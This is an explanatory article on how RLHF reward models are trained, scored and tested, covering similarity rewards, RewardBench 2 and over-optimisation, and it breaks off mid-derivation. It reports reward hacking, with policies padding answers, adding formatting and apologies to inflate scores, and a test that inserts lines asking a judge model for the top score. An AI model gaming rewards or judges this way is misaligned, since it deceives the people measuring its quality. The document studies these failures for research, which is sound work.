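# Reward models that look beyond the text and keep pace with the model they judge

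## What a reward model does, and what "semantic" and "real-time" mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response to others. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of training methods that made ChatGPT and its successors answer questions instead of continuing the text they received. The language model being trained, which writes the responses, is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action.

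The usual recipe has three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote. Next, they collect human judgements about pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the policy write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a practical reason for continuing past the first stage: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

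The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, and the standard way of training a reward model uses only that preference. It doesn't record why the person chose the answer, so the reason could be the correct name, the caution or the greater length. Training on many such pairs fits the score to whatever features of the text were more common in preferred answers.

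### From a hidden state to a score

Most reward models are language models with one small part replaced. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. According to Liu and colleagues, this vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, and 12,288 in GPT-3. In an ordinary language model, a final component uses the last layer's hidden states to predict the next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace that component with a scoring head, usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each entry of one hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products.

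That hidden state belongs to the last token of the response. A model that processes text from left to right computes each token's hidden state from that token and everything before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt and response. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook with the same title as the survey, selects this vector, normally the one at the end-of-text marker. A standard reward model therefore gives one score to a finished response, without separate scores for each sentence or step.

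The human data are comparisons and the output is a number, so training needs a rule that connects them. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, so the correction to the weights is larger. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

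The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the fit either. A score of 2.0 for a poem and 1.0 for tax advice is therefore no evidence that the poem was better. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the scale by convention or relying only on the rankings that the scores produce. They also point out that if the hidden states stay fixed and only the scoring head learns, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, a well-understood statistical method.

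### One prompt through the training loop

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, a design that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. In the paper's dialogue experiments, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every training step. That made 512 responses a step, far more than human annotators could judge without holding up training. A separate model with 8 billion parameters scored them. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller example of four responses to one prompt that receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

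Raw rewards make a poor training signal. If the same four responses had scored 101 to 104, a naive update would strongly raise the probability of all of them, even though their order was the same. Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this, and the model is trained on the remainder, called the advantage. *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to human feedback, uses the mean reward of the other responses in the group as each response's baseline. With scores of 1 to 4, the best response has a reward of 4 and the other three average 2, so its advantage is 2. The subtraction also cancels the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined.

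Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a closely related method, subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each response's reward, counting that response in the mean, and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.67 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | −1.34 |

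Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, but the practical gain is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, calls the effect "slightly cleaner, not different in kind", and Lambert shows algebraically that without the division the two advantages differ only by a constant factor, 4/3 for a group of four and 8/7 for a group of eight. The division matters more when the rewards are close together. If the four rewards were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, RLOO would give the best response an advantage of 0.2, a tenth of what it got before, while GRPO would still give it 1.34. When a reward model gives the responses nearly equal scores, GRPO therefore amplifies the small differences between them, some of which will be noise.

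Training then makes every token of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All the tokens share the same advantage because the reward model gives the whole response a single score. Huang and colleagues train on each batch twice, and by the second pass the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the responses. Their objective therefore includes the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a response with a positive advantage adds nothing further to the objective once it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled.

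Clipping restrains a single step. Over many steps the restraint comes from the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. *Aligning to What?* (2025) writes it as a deduction from the reward:

reward after penalty = reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model).

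Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a reward of 4 to 3.7. A response of 200 tokens reaches that factor of 20 if each token becomes only 1.5% more likely. The KL divergence between the two models is the average of this logarithm over the responses the policy writes. Implementations differ on where to put the penalty. RLOO traditionally subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages, as in the formula, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Huang and colleagues use RLOO advantages with a separate penalty term in the loss.

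The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without some restraint, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. That leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. But the penalty grows with distance from the starting point, whether the policy has found better answers or a flaw in the reward model. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off, a habit that spread with training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. That is weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward comes from a learned model of human taste.

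In this standard loop, the reference model and the reward model stay frozen while the policy changes. With each step, the policy's responses differ a little more from those the reward model was trained on.

### Scoring without training

A reward model is also useful when the policy's weights stay fixed. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Of the four responses above, the user would receive the one that scored 4. The policy has to generate N times as much text as it would for a single response. Adding a constant to every score again doesn't affect the choice, because only the order within the group matters. Lambert writes that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

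A system can also intervene earlier, during decoding, while the model is writing its response token by token. A scorer rates several prefixes (the parts of responses written so far), and the system continues the promising ones and drops the others. A standard reward model is poorly suited to this because it learned to score at the last token of a finished response, which a prefix doesn't have. Lambert describes some alternatives. A process reward model learns from labels on individual reasoning steps and gives a score at the end of each step, so a search can drop weak candidates early. An outcome reward model estimates the probability, at every token, that the finished answer will be correct. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from any prefix.

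### Two meanings of "semantic"

"Semantic" means having to do with meaning, and in work on rewards the word covers two things that have little in common.

One is similarity to a reference text. Somebody supplies a reference answer, and an embedding model converts both it and the response into vectors, placing passages with similar meanings close together. The score is typically the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the question about South Africa, the reference might be "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa", and the score would measure how close each answer is to that sentence. This is called a similarity reward, and calculating it requires a reference text but no human preferences.

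The other meaning, used in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, concerns the reward model's own representation of the text. A standard reward model computes a hidden state from the words of the prompt and response and turns it into a score, without needing a reference. Huang and colleagues call this surface semantic information, and by going "beyond semantics" they mean adding hidden states from the policy as an input. A criticism of similarity rewards is therefore not a criticism of reward models in general, and an improvement on text-only reward models may not help a similarity reward.

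The phrase is a little loose even in their own terms, since they hold that the policy's hidden states contain semantic information about the text as well as information about the policy's internal state. For a response of 512 tokens, a policy the size of LLaMA 7B computes about two million hidden-state values in its last layer alone. In the standard loop, none of these reach the reward model, which receives only the tokens. Anyone with the text and the policy's weights can recompute these values, so any information they contain beyond the text must come from the weights, which are the state of the policy at that point in its training.

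### Two meanings of "real-time"

A real-time system keeps pace with a process as it happens. For a reward model, that process can be the training of the policy or the writing of a single response.

Huang and colleagues use "real-time" to describe how the reward model is trained. It receives a small update after each update of the policy, so that it keeps up as the policy's responses change. It still scores each response only after the policy has finished it.

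Scoring a response while it is being written works on the scale of tokens or sentences. The score has to arrive early enough for the system to change course or stop. The scorer may not have been updated for months.

A design can have either property without the other. A frozen process reward model that prunes branches during a search scores unfinished text but does not adapt to later changes in the policy. R2M adapts to those changes but does not score unfinished text. The value function in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, has both properties. As Lambert describes it, the value function gives an estimate at every token, and its training targets change with the policy because they come from the policy's latest responses. However, its estimates serve as baselines, and the reward it learns to predict comes from a reward model that stays frozen.

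## Why scores based on meaning miss bad responses

A similarity reward helps only when responses closer to the reference also tend to be better. That depends on the task and on how the score combines many small similarities into one number.

### How similarity scores work

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between one vector for each text. For vectors u and v,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

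The numerator adds up the products of matching entries, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Because one vector represents the whole response, a wrong name among 200 words may barely change that vector.

BERTScore, a metric from 2019, works token by token. A language model computes a vector for every token of the reference and the response, each in its context. The metric then pairs every token with its closest match in the other text and takes averages:

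- recall is the average, over the reference's tokens, of the cosine similarity to the closest token in the response;
- precision is the average, over the response's tokens, of the cosine similarity to the closest token in the reference;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A response that leaves out part of the reference has low recall, and one that adds unrelated material has low precision. ROUGE-L, an older metric that doesn't use vectors, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

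### On topic but wrong

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) gives "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as an example of phrases that have high embedding similarity but name different places. If the reference is "She lives in New York", the response "She lives in Los Angeles" is wrong, while "Her home is New York" is right.

If identical words have a similarity of 1, and "New" and "York" match "Los" and "Angeles" at 0.8, the wrong answer has a BERTScore of 0.92, the average of three perfect matches and two at 0.8. If "She" matches "Her" at 0.8, "lives" matches "home" at 0.7, and "in" matches "is" at 0.6, the right answer averages 0.82, including two perfect matches for the city. Precision and recall are equal here because the sentences have the same number of words.

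| Response | BERTScore F1 (assumed similarities) | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| She lives in Los Angeles (wrong) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Her home is New York (right) | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The wrong answer scores higher because it copies the reference's phrasing, and because two large American cities appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Counting exact word matches penalizes the wrong answer more, since "Los Angeles" now gets no credit. But it also gives the right answer no credit for its synonyms, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

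In FLIP, a method from Wang and colleagues, a language model reads a response and infers the instruction most likely to have produced it. The reward is the similarity between that inferred instruction and the real one. The user's prompt serves as the reference text, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on RewardBench2, a benchmark in which a scorer picks the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25%. Averaged over four sizes of the Qwen3 model, accuracy was 37.4% with word-overlap F1, 36.1% with BERTScore and 27.7% with one RoBERTa-Large vector per instruction. The gap between the first two is small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models. After reading examples by hand, they suggest that BERTScore scores related but different requests too highly. "List three causes of the French Revolution" is close in meaning to a request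 for an overview of the revolution that focuses on its causes, but a good answer to one is a poor answer to the other. The low figure for RoBERTa-Large is weaker evidence against scores based on meaning, because RoBERTa-Large is a general language model, not an encoder specialised in comparing sentences.

Their results are more informative when broken down by type of failure. Below, small models have up to 8 billion parameters and medium models have 12 to 32 billion.

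| What the scorer has to detect | FLIP, 13 small models | FLIP, 6 medium models |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic responses | 59.6% | 70.3% |
| Factual errors | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Mathematical errors | 27.2% | 26.3% |
| Departures from precise instructions | 23.3% | 24.5% |

FLIP is good at finding responses that drift off topic, and larger models make it better. On the other three tasks it scores close to chance at either size. Even a model that infers questions well will infer roughly the same question from a response with a wrong date. But some errors can change the inferred question. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the response is "pandas", the inferred question may be about China. When the medium models compared responses two at a time instead, they reached 32.9% on factual errors and 36.1% on mathematics. For small models, though, FLIP had the best average on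 all four tasks, so a similarity score can still be the better choice when the alternative is a weak judge.

### Training on similarity

A metric that ranks responses imperfectly might still improve a policy over thousands of updates. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* by training the same models with four different rewards. They used GRPO with groups of four responses and about 29,500 prompts, each with a reference answer. The prompts came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations (ELI5), a set of instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model (Alpaca), and a set whose prompts were written by language models to fit existing documents (LongForm).

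Two of the four rewards were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third, GRM-LLaMA-3B, is a standard general reward model that learned from 80,000 preference comparisons and needs no reference. The fourth was PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues built for the study. It has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the response as one string, and a scoring head predicts a quality rating. It learned from 19,000 responses rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (a 4 became 0.75). Like a similarity reward, PrefBERT uses a reference, but it learned from the ratings which differences from the reference matter.

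GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Training on similarity scores had made the answers worse. The 3-billion-parameter model earned a 4 or 5 on 53.2% of prompts before training, 47.9% after training on BERTScore and 40.7% after training on ROUGE-L. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 38.9% to 6.5% with BERTScore and 8.8% with ROUGE-L. Training on PrefBERT raised the share to 70.7% for the larger model and 65.4% for the smaller.

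Human raters were less harsh than GPT-4. Four of the study's authors used the same criteria to rate answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each dataset, without seeing which model wrote each answer.

| Reward used to train the 3B model | Mean rating, GPT-4 | Mean rating, people | Rated 4 or 5, GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5, people | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
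| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

The similarity rewards had little effect, good or bad, according to the human ratings. The size of PrefBERT's lead is uncertain because the published figures conflict. Its overall human rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.60 and 3.50, and an average cannot be lower than all of its components. PrefBERT beat ROUGE-L by 0.05 points on the overall figures, but by about 0.35 if the dataset figures are right.

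The models trained on similarity tended to stay on topic without doing the task. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, they often replied with a general definition of each. Such a reply contains the right terms and resembles many possible references. Li and colleagues also report that the rewards barely rose during training, with ROUGE-L increasing by 0.05 and BERTScore by 0.25. They suspect that the signal was too weak. GRPO could make this worse by amplifying tiny differences in phrasing.

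A September 2026 experiment on a different task supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from a single hidden state of a language model. For each text they sampled eight reconstructions and used a reward to choose a better and a worse one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. One version used BERTScore as the reward. Another used a gist score, for which a second model answered a question about the text's main point using only the reconstruction, and a judge marked the answer.

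| Reward | BERTScore F1 | Gist score | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore. Training on the gist score lowered BERTScore but made the reconstructions far more useful for answering questions. Some of that gain is expected, because the same judge was used for the reward and the final test. But the detail score, which covers specific facts and was not part of that reward, also rose. This is evidence that BERTScore can be a weak training signal, though the comparison covers only one model, one layer and one round of training.

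Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the New York problem directly by extracting the proper nouns and numbers from both texts and rewarding exact matches. If the original mentions Alice, Paris and 2024 and the reconstruction mentions Alice and London, one item matches and F1 is 0.4. Used alone, this reward barely changed the gist and detail scores. Their final reward weighted exact matches at 30% and gist and detail at 35% each.

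### When preserving meaning is the goal

Similarity rewards make more sense in translation, where a good output must mean the same as the source. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used one to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Chinese and Tibetan and to write Tibetan headlines. Tibetan training text is scarce and covers few subjects, so ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce each reference token by token, can damage its existing skills in other languages.

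To measure similarity in meaning, they trained an encoder on parallel Chinese and Tibetan sentences so that translations of each other would get similar vectors, and checked it on sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence. The reward was zero up to a threshold, set at the similarity the model had reached after a short round of fine-tuning, and then rose linearly to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would earn 0.6. They gave this reward a weight of 1.5 and added 1 point if the output was entirely in the target language.

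The language check was necessary because the encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a mixture of the two can have the right meaning and score well while being useless as a translation. Without the check, the model often wrote such mixtures. In a version that combined the encoder's score with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, removing the check cut the final similarity from 0.62 to 0.23.

With the full reward, similarity to the reference translations rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Fine-tuning on all the data scored higher on both, with a similarity of 0.83 and a BLEU of 0.60, even though the reinforcement learning was optimising similarity. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the reinforcement-learned model's in 33.5%.

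Training with the similarity reward gave better results on other measures. On a Chinese reading test, the translator trained with reinforcement learning scored 46.97 and the fine-tuned one 41.82. On headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, the judge preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning by 51.2% to 35.1%, although its headlines overlapped less with the references. No human judges took part. The learning rates differed by a factor of 40, and fine-tuning made three passes over the data while reinforcement learning made one. Zhang and colleagues credit the preserved Chinese ability to the semantic reward and constrained updates, but much of it may come from changing the model less.

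The experiments suggest that a similarity reward is enough when the reference contains nearly everything a good response must say and different wording does no harm. The encoder also has to detect the errors that matter, with a separate check for those it misses, such as the wrong language or the wrong name. Translation and close paraphrase nearly meet these conditions. Advice, explanation and argument mostly don't, because a good answer can differ from the reference far more than a bad one that changes a single word.

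### Cues that accompany quality

A learned reward model needs no reference, and it can in principle learn that one wrong word spoils an answer. But it has the same weakness as in the South African example, because any feature that is more common in the chosen responses helps it predict the choice, whether or not that feature was the reason for the choice.

Length is the simplest case. Suppose the longer response won 60% of the comparisons in a training set. A reward model with no other information would minimize its loss by scoring the longer response 0.41 higher, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts that difference into a 60% chance of winning. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.673. The score difference correctly predicts how often the longer response wins, but it becomes harmful in reinforcement learning because a policy can make any response longer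 without making it better. If four responses are equally good and their scores rise in even steps with length alone, GRPO gives the longest an advantage of 1.34, the same as it would give if that response were the best.

Something similar happened when Li and colleagues trained a policy on rewards from GRM-LLaMA-3B. The reward rose with response length, and by step 60 the policy was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The finished model averaged 710 words an answer, up from 194 before training. GPT-4 gave it a mean rating of 3.99, the highest of all the GRPO-trained models. People gave it 2.55, well below their rating of the model it started from, and complained that its answers were wordy and incomplete. The answers may have been incomplete because the token limit cut them off.

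GPT-4 and the human raters both had conciseness among their criteria, so different instructions don't explain their disagreement. Li and colleagues attribute it to the known tendency of language-model judges to favour long answers. If an automatic evaluation shares the reward model's bias, a policy that exploits that bias will score well on it. The human ratings are limited evidence too, because the raters were co-authors and a 710-word answer is easy to recognise even without a name on it. Their dislike of the verbose model also varied with the task. They gave it a 4 or a 5 on 47.5% of the Alpaca prompts, the same share as a 72-billion-parameter model received, but on only 15% of the Reddit questions.

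Formatting is harder to judge. The starting model used headings, lists or other markdown in 28.9% of its answers. After training with GRM-LLaMA-3B the share was 66.8%, and with PrefBERT it was 81.3%. The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore used slightly less markdown than the starting model. Annotators often remarked that the formatted answers were easier to read, so some of the reward was deserved. But PrefBERT, which avoided the most severe length bias, may be biased toward formatting. Comparing whole answers can't show whether it is, because the formatted answers also had different content.

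Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had unintentionally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During policy training, apologies became more and more frequent until the run collapsed. An apology suits a conversation in which the model has made a mistake or can't help, so preferred answers in such conversations may often have included one. Training didn't require the reward model to learn that apologies were appropriate only there. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism is the same as with length. A phrase that was a reasonable clue in the training data became useless once the policy could add it to every response. The paper also lists emojis and certain short word sequences among the patterns that policies exploit.

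The cleanest test for such a cue changes the style of a response but not its content, so any change in score must come from the style. Wang and colleagues ran a related test on language models that act as judges. They took a rejected response and inserted a line asking for the highest score, a line telling the judge always to choose this response, or a paraphrase of the user's instruction. None of these improves the answer. The paraphrase is an attack on FLIP in particular, because it makes the original instruction easier to infer. FLIP still picked the best response more often than direct judging did at every model size they tried. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found text that raised a judge's score when added to a response.

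Meaningless text can raise a score. The Bradley-Terry loss shapes scores only for the kinds of responses that appear in the comparisons, and nobody collects preferences between strings of random tokens. The score for such a string is therefore arbitrary and can be higher than the score for a good answer. The KL penalty makes a policy unlikely to produce these strings, because the reference model gives them very low probability. A policy can more easily learn to add length, headings and apologies, since the reference model already produces them often.

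## How reward models are tested: preference data and over-optimisation

A cue such as length can help a reward model predict people's choices but harm a policy trained on the model's scores. Researchers therefore measure how often the scores agree with existing preference labels, and also optimise responses against the scores to see how long true quality keeps rising.

### Accuracy on labelled pairs

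Each test item contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The reward model scores each response separately, and the item counts as correct if the better response gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of correct items, and random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 2.0 and 1.9 count the same as scores of 9 and 1.

Labels come from people in some datasets, such as PRISM, and from models in others. UltraFeedback, a large 2023 dataset that many reward models learn from, contains responses from a range of language models, rated by GPT-4. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among human-annotated datasets, but high accuracy on its labels means agreement with GPT-4. Researchers also replace the labels when an experiment needs a consistent standard.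 For *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabelled UltraFeedback with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, and treated its scores as the truth.

They then trained five reward models to guide the same policy, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. One was trained only on pairs of responses the policy had written, another only on UltraFeedback's responses, and the other three on mixtures of the two.

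| Training prompts paired with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Choosing by accuracy on the existing dataset would select the last reward model, which is the worst of the five at ranking the policy's responses. Its accuracy falls from 76.2% to 58.7%, probably in part because the policy's pairs are harder to rank. Two responses from one small model tend to be more alike than responses from two different models. But harder pairs don't explain why the order of the five nearly reverses. A half-and-half mixture lost little accuracy on either measure.

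These figures describe the policy before reinforcement learning. Training changes the policy's responses, so even pairs it wrote itself go out of date. The reward model that favoured apologies, which Huang and colleagues describe, could have done well on a test set with few misplaced apologies.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues tested FLIP. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most accuracy benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later run on the finished policy, which can make a reward model look more predictive than it is. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty such tests and found no overlap. Outside the Ties domain, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the responses come from 20 models and some human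 writers.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | How the labels were made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Reject responses with factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Detect whether a response obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
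| Safety | 450 | Tell proper compliance or refusal from improper | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Reject off-topic responses | A model rewrote the prompt to produce off-topic responses |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | Manual check |

The Ties domain tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 1.0 for brown pass. If red scored 5.0 instead, the ranking would still be correct, but a policy trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

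The best reward model in the published results averaged 84.1% overall and scored 66.3% on precise instructions. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain contains, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well reward models work in use. For best-of-N sampling, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, with prompts drawn from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. An 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the responses. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it picked. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality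 was the most predictive.

RewardBench 2 scores tracked the PPO results much less closely. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. The policy started at 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from as low as 49.8 to as high as 68.5 brought the policy to about that level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved it. These had started from a different branch of the model family than the policy (Llama Instruct instead of Tulu) or had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Reducing the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

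Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to this mismatch between reward model and policy, but their experiment doesn't show how the mismatch causes them. An inability to rank the starting policy's responses doesn't fully explain the failures, because the same policy wrote the responses for the best-of-N test, where benchmark scores remained a good guide. Unlike best-of-N, PPO changes the policy's responses during training and uses the sizes of the scores, and either difference could matter. The study also reports only the best checkpoint from each training run, which hides any later decline. It therefore tests how much a reward model can help, but provides little evidence about how long training can safely continue.

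### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the sizes matter. For example, two reward models could each score the four responses that a policy is equally likely to write.

| | True quality | Scores from model A | Scores from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Response 2 | 3 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Response 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
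| Response 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.000125 | 0.17 |

In basic policy-gradient training, the push on each response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. When all the responses are equally likely, average true quality initially rises in proportion to the sum of

(quality − average quality) × (score − average score).

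The sum is 0.05 for model A and 1.6 for model B, so B improves the policy 32 times as fast at first, despite its mistake. But with unlimited training and no KL penalty, A would lead the policy to response 1, with a quality of 4, while B would lead it to response 2, with a quality of 3.

Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training, however accurate the reward model is. The bound also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

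Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the differences, giving a variance of 0.111. The five trained reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. When each model was used to train the Pythia policy with RLOO, the artificial one, though perfectly accurate, raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate trained ones. During the first couple of epochs, using some of the trained reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, their advantage shrank, and true reward could start to fall.

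After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but that result depends heavily on the artificial reward model, and the comparison includes only a handful of reward models. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but did not produce the best true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best of the four also differed between policies.

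The training algorithm can change the conclusion. GRPO rescales each group's scores, so A would improve the policy about 15% faster than B in the example above, provided noise didn't obscure the 0.01 gaps between A's scores. In best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The gold-reward experiment

Over-optimisation appears as responses move away from the fixed set on which accuracy is measured. To measure it, people would have to make new judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. They called that model's score the gold reward.

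The gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and measured the gold reward of the results. The gold reward never influenced the optimisation directly. As the proxy's score kept rising, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell.

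To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which they called d. For best-of-N, the KL divergence has a simple formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing among 16 responses gives 1.84 and a d of 1.35. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the fitted curves were

best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d).

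Here a sets the early gain and b sets the strength of the later loss. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method, so their values differ between the two formulas.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b × d.

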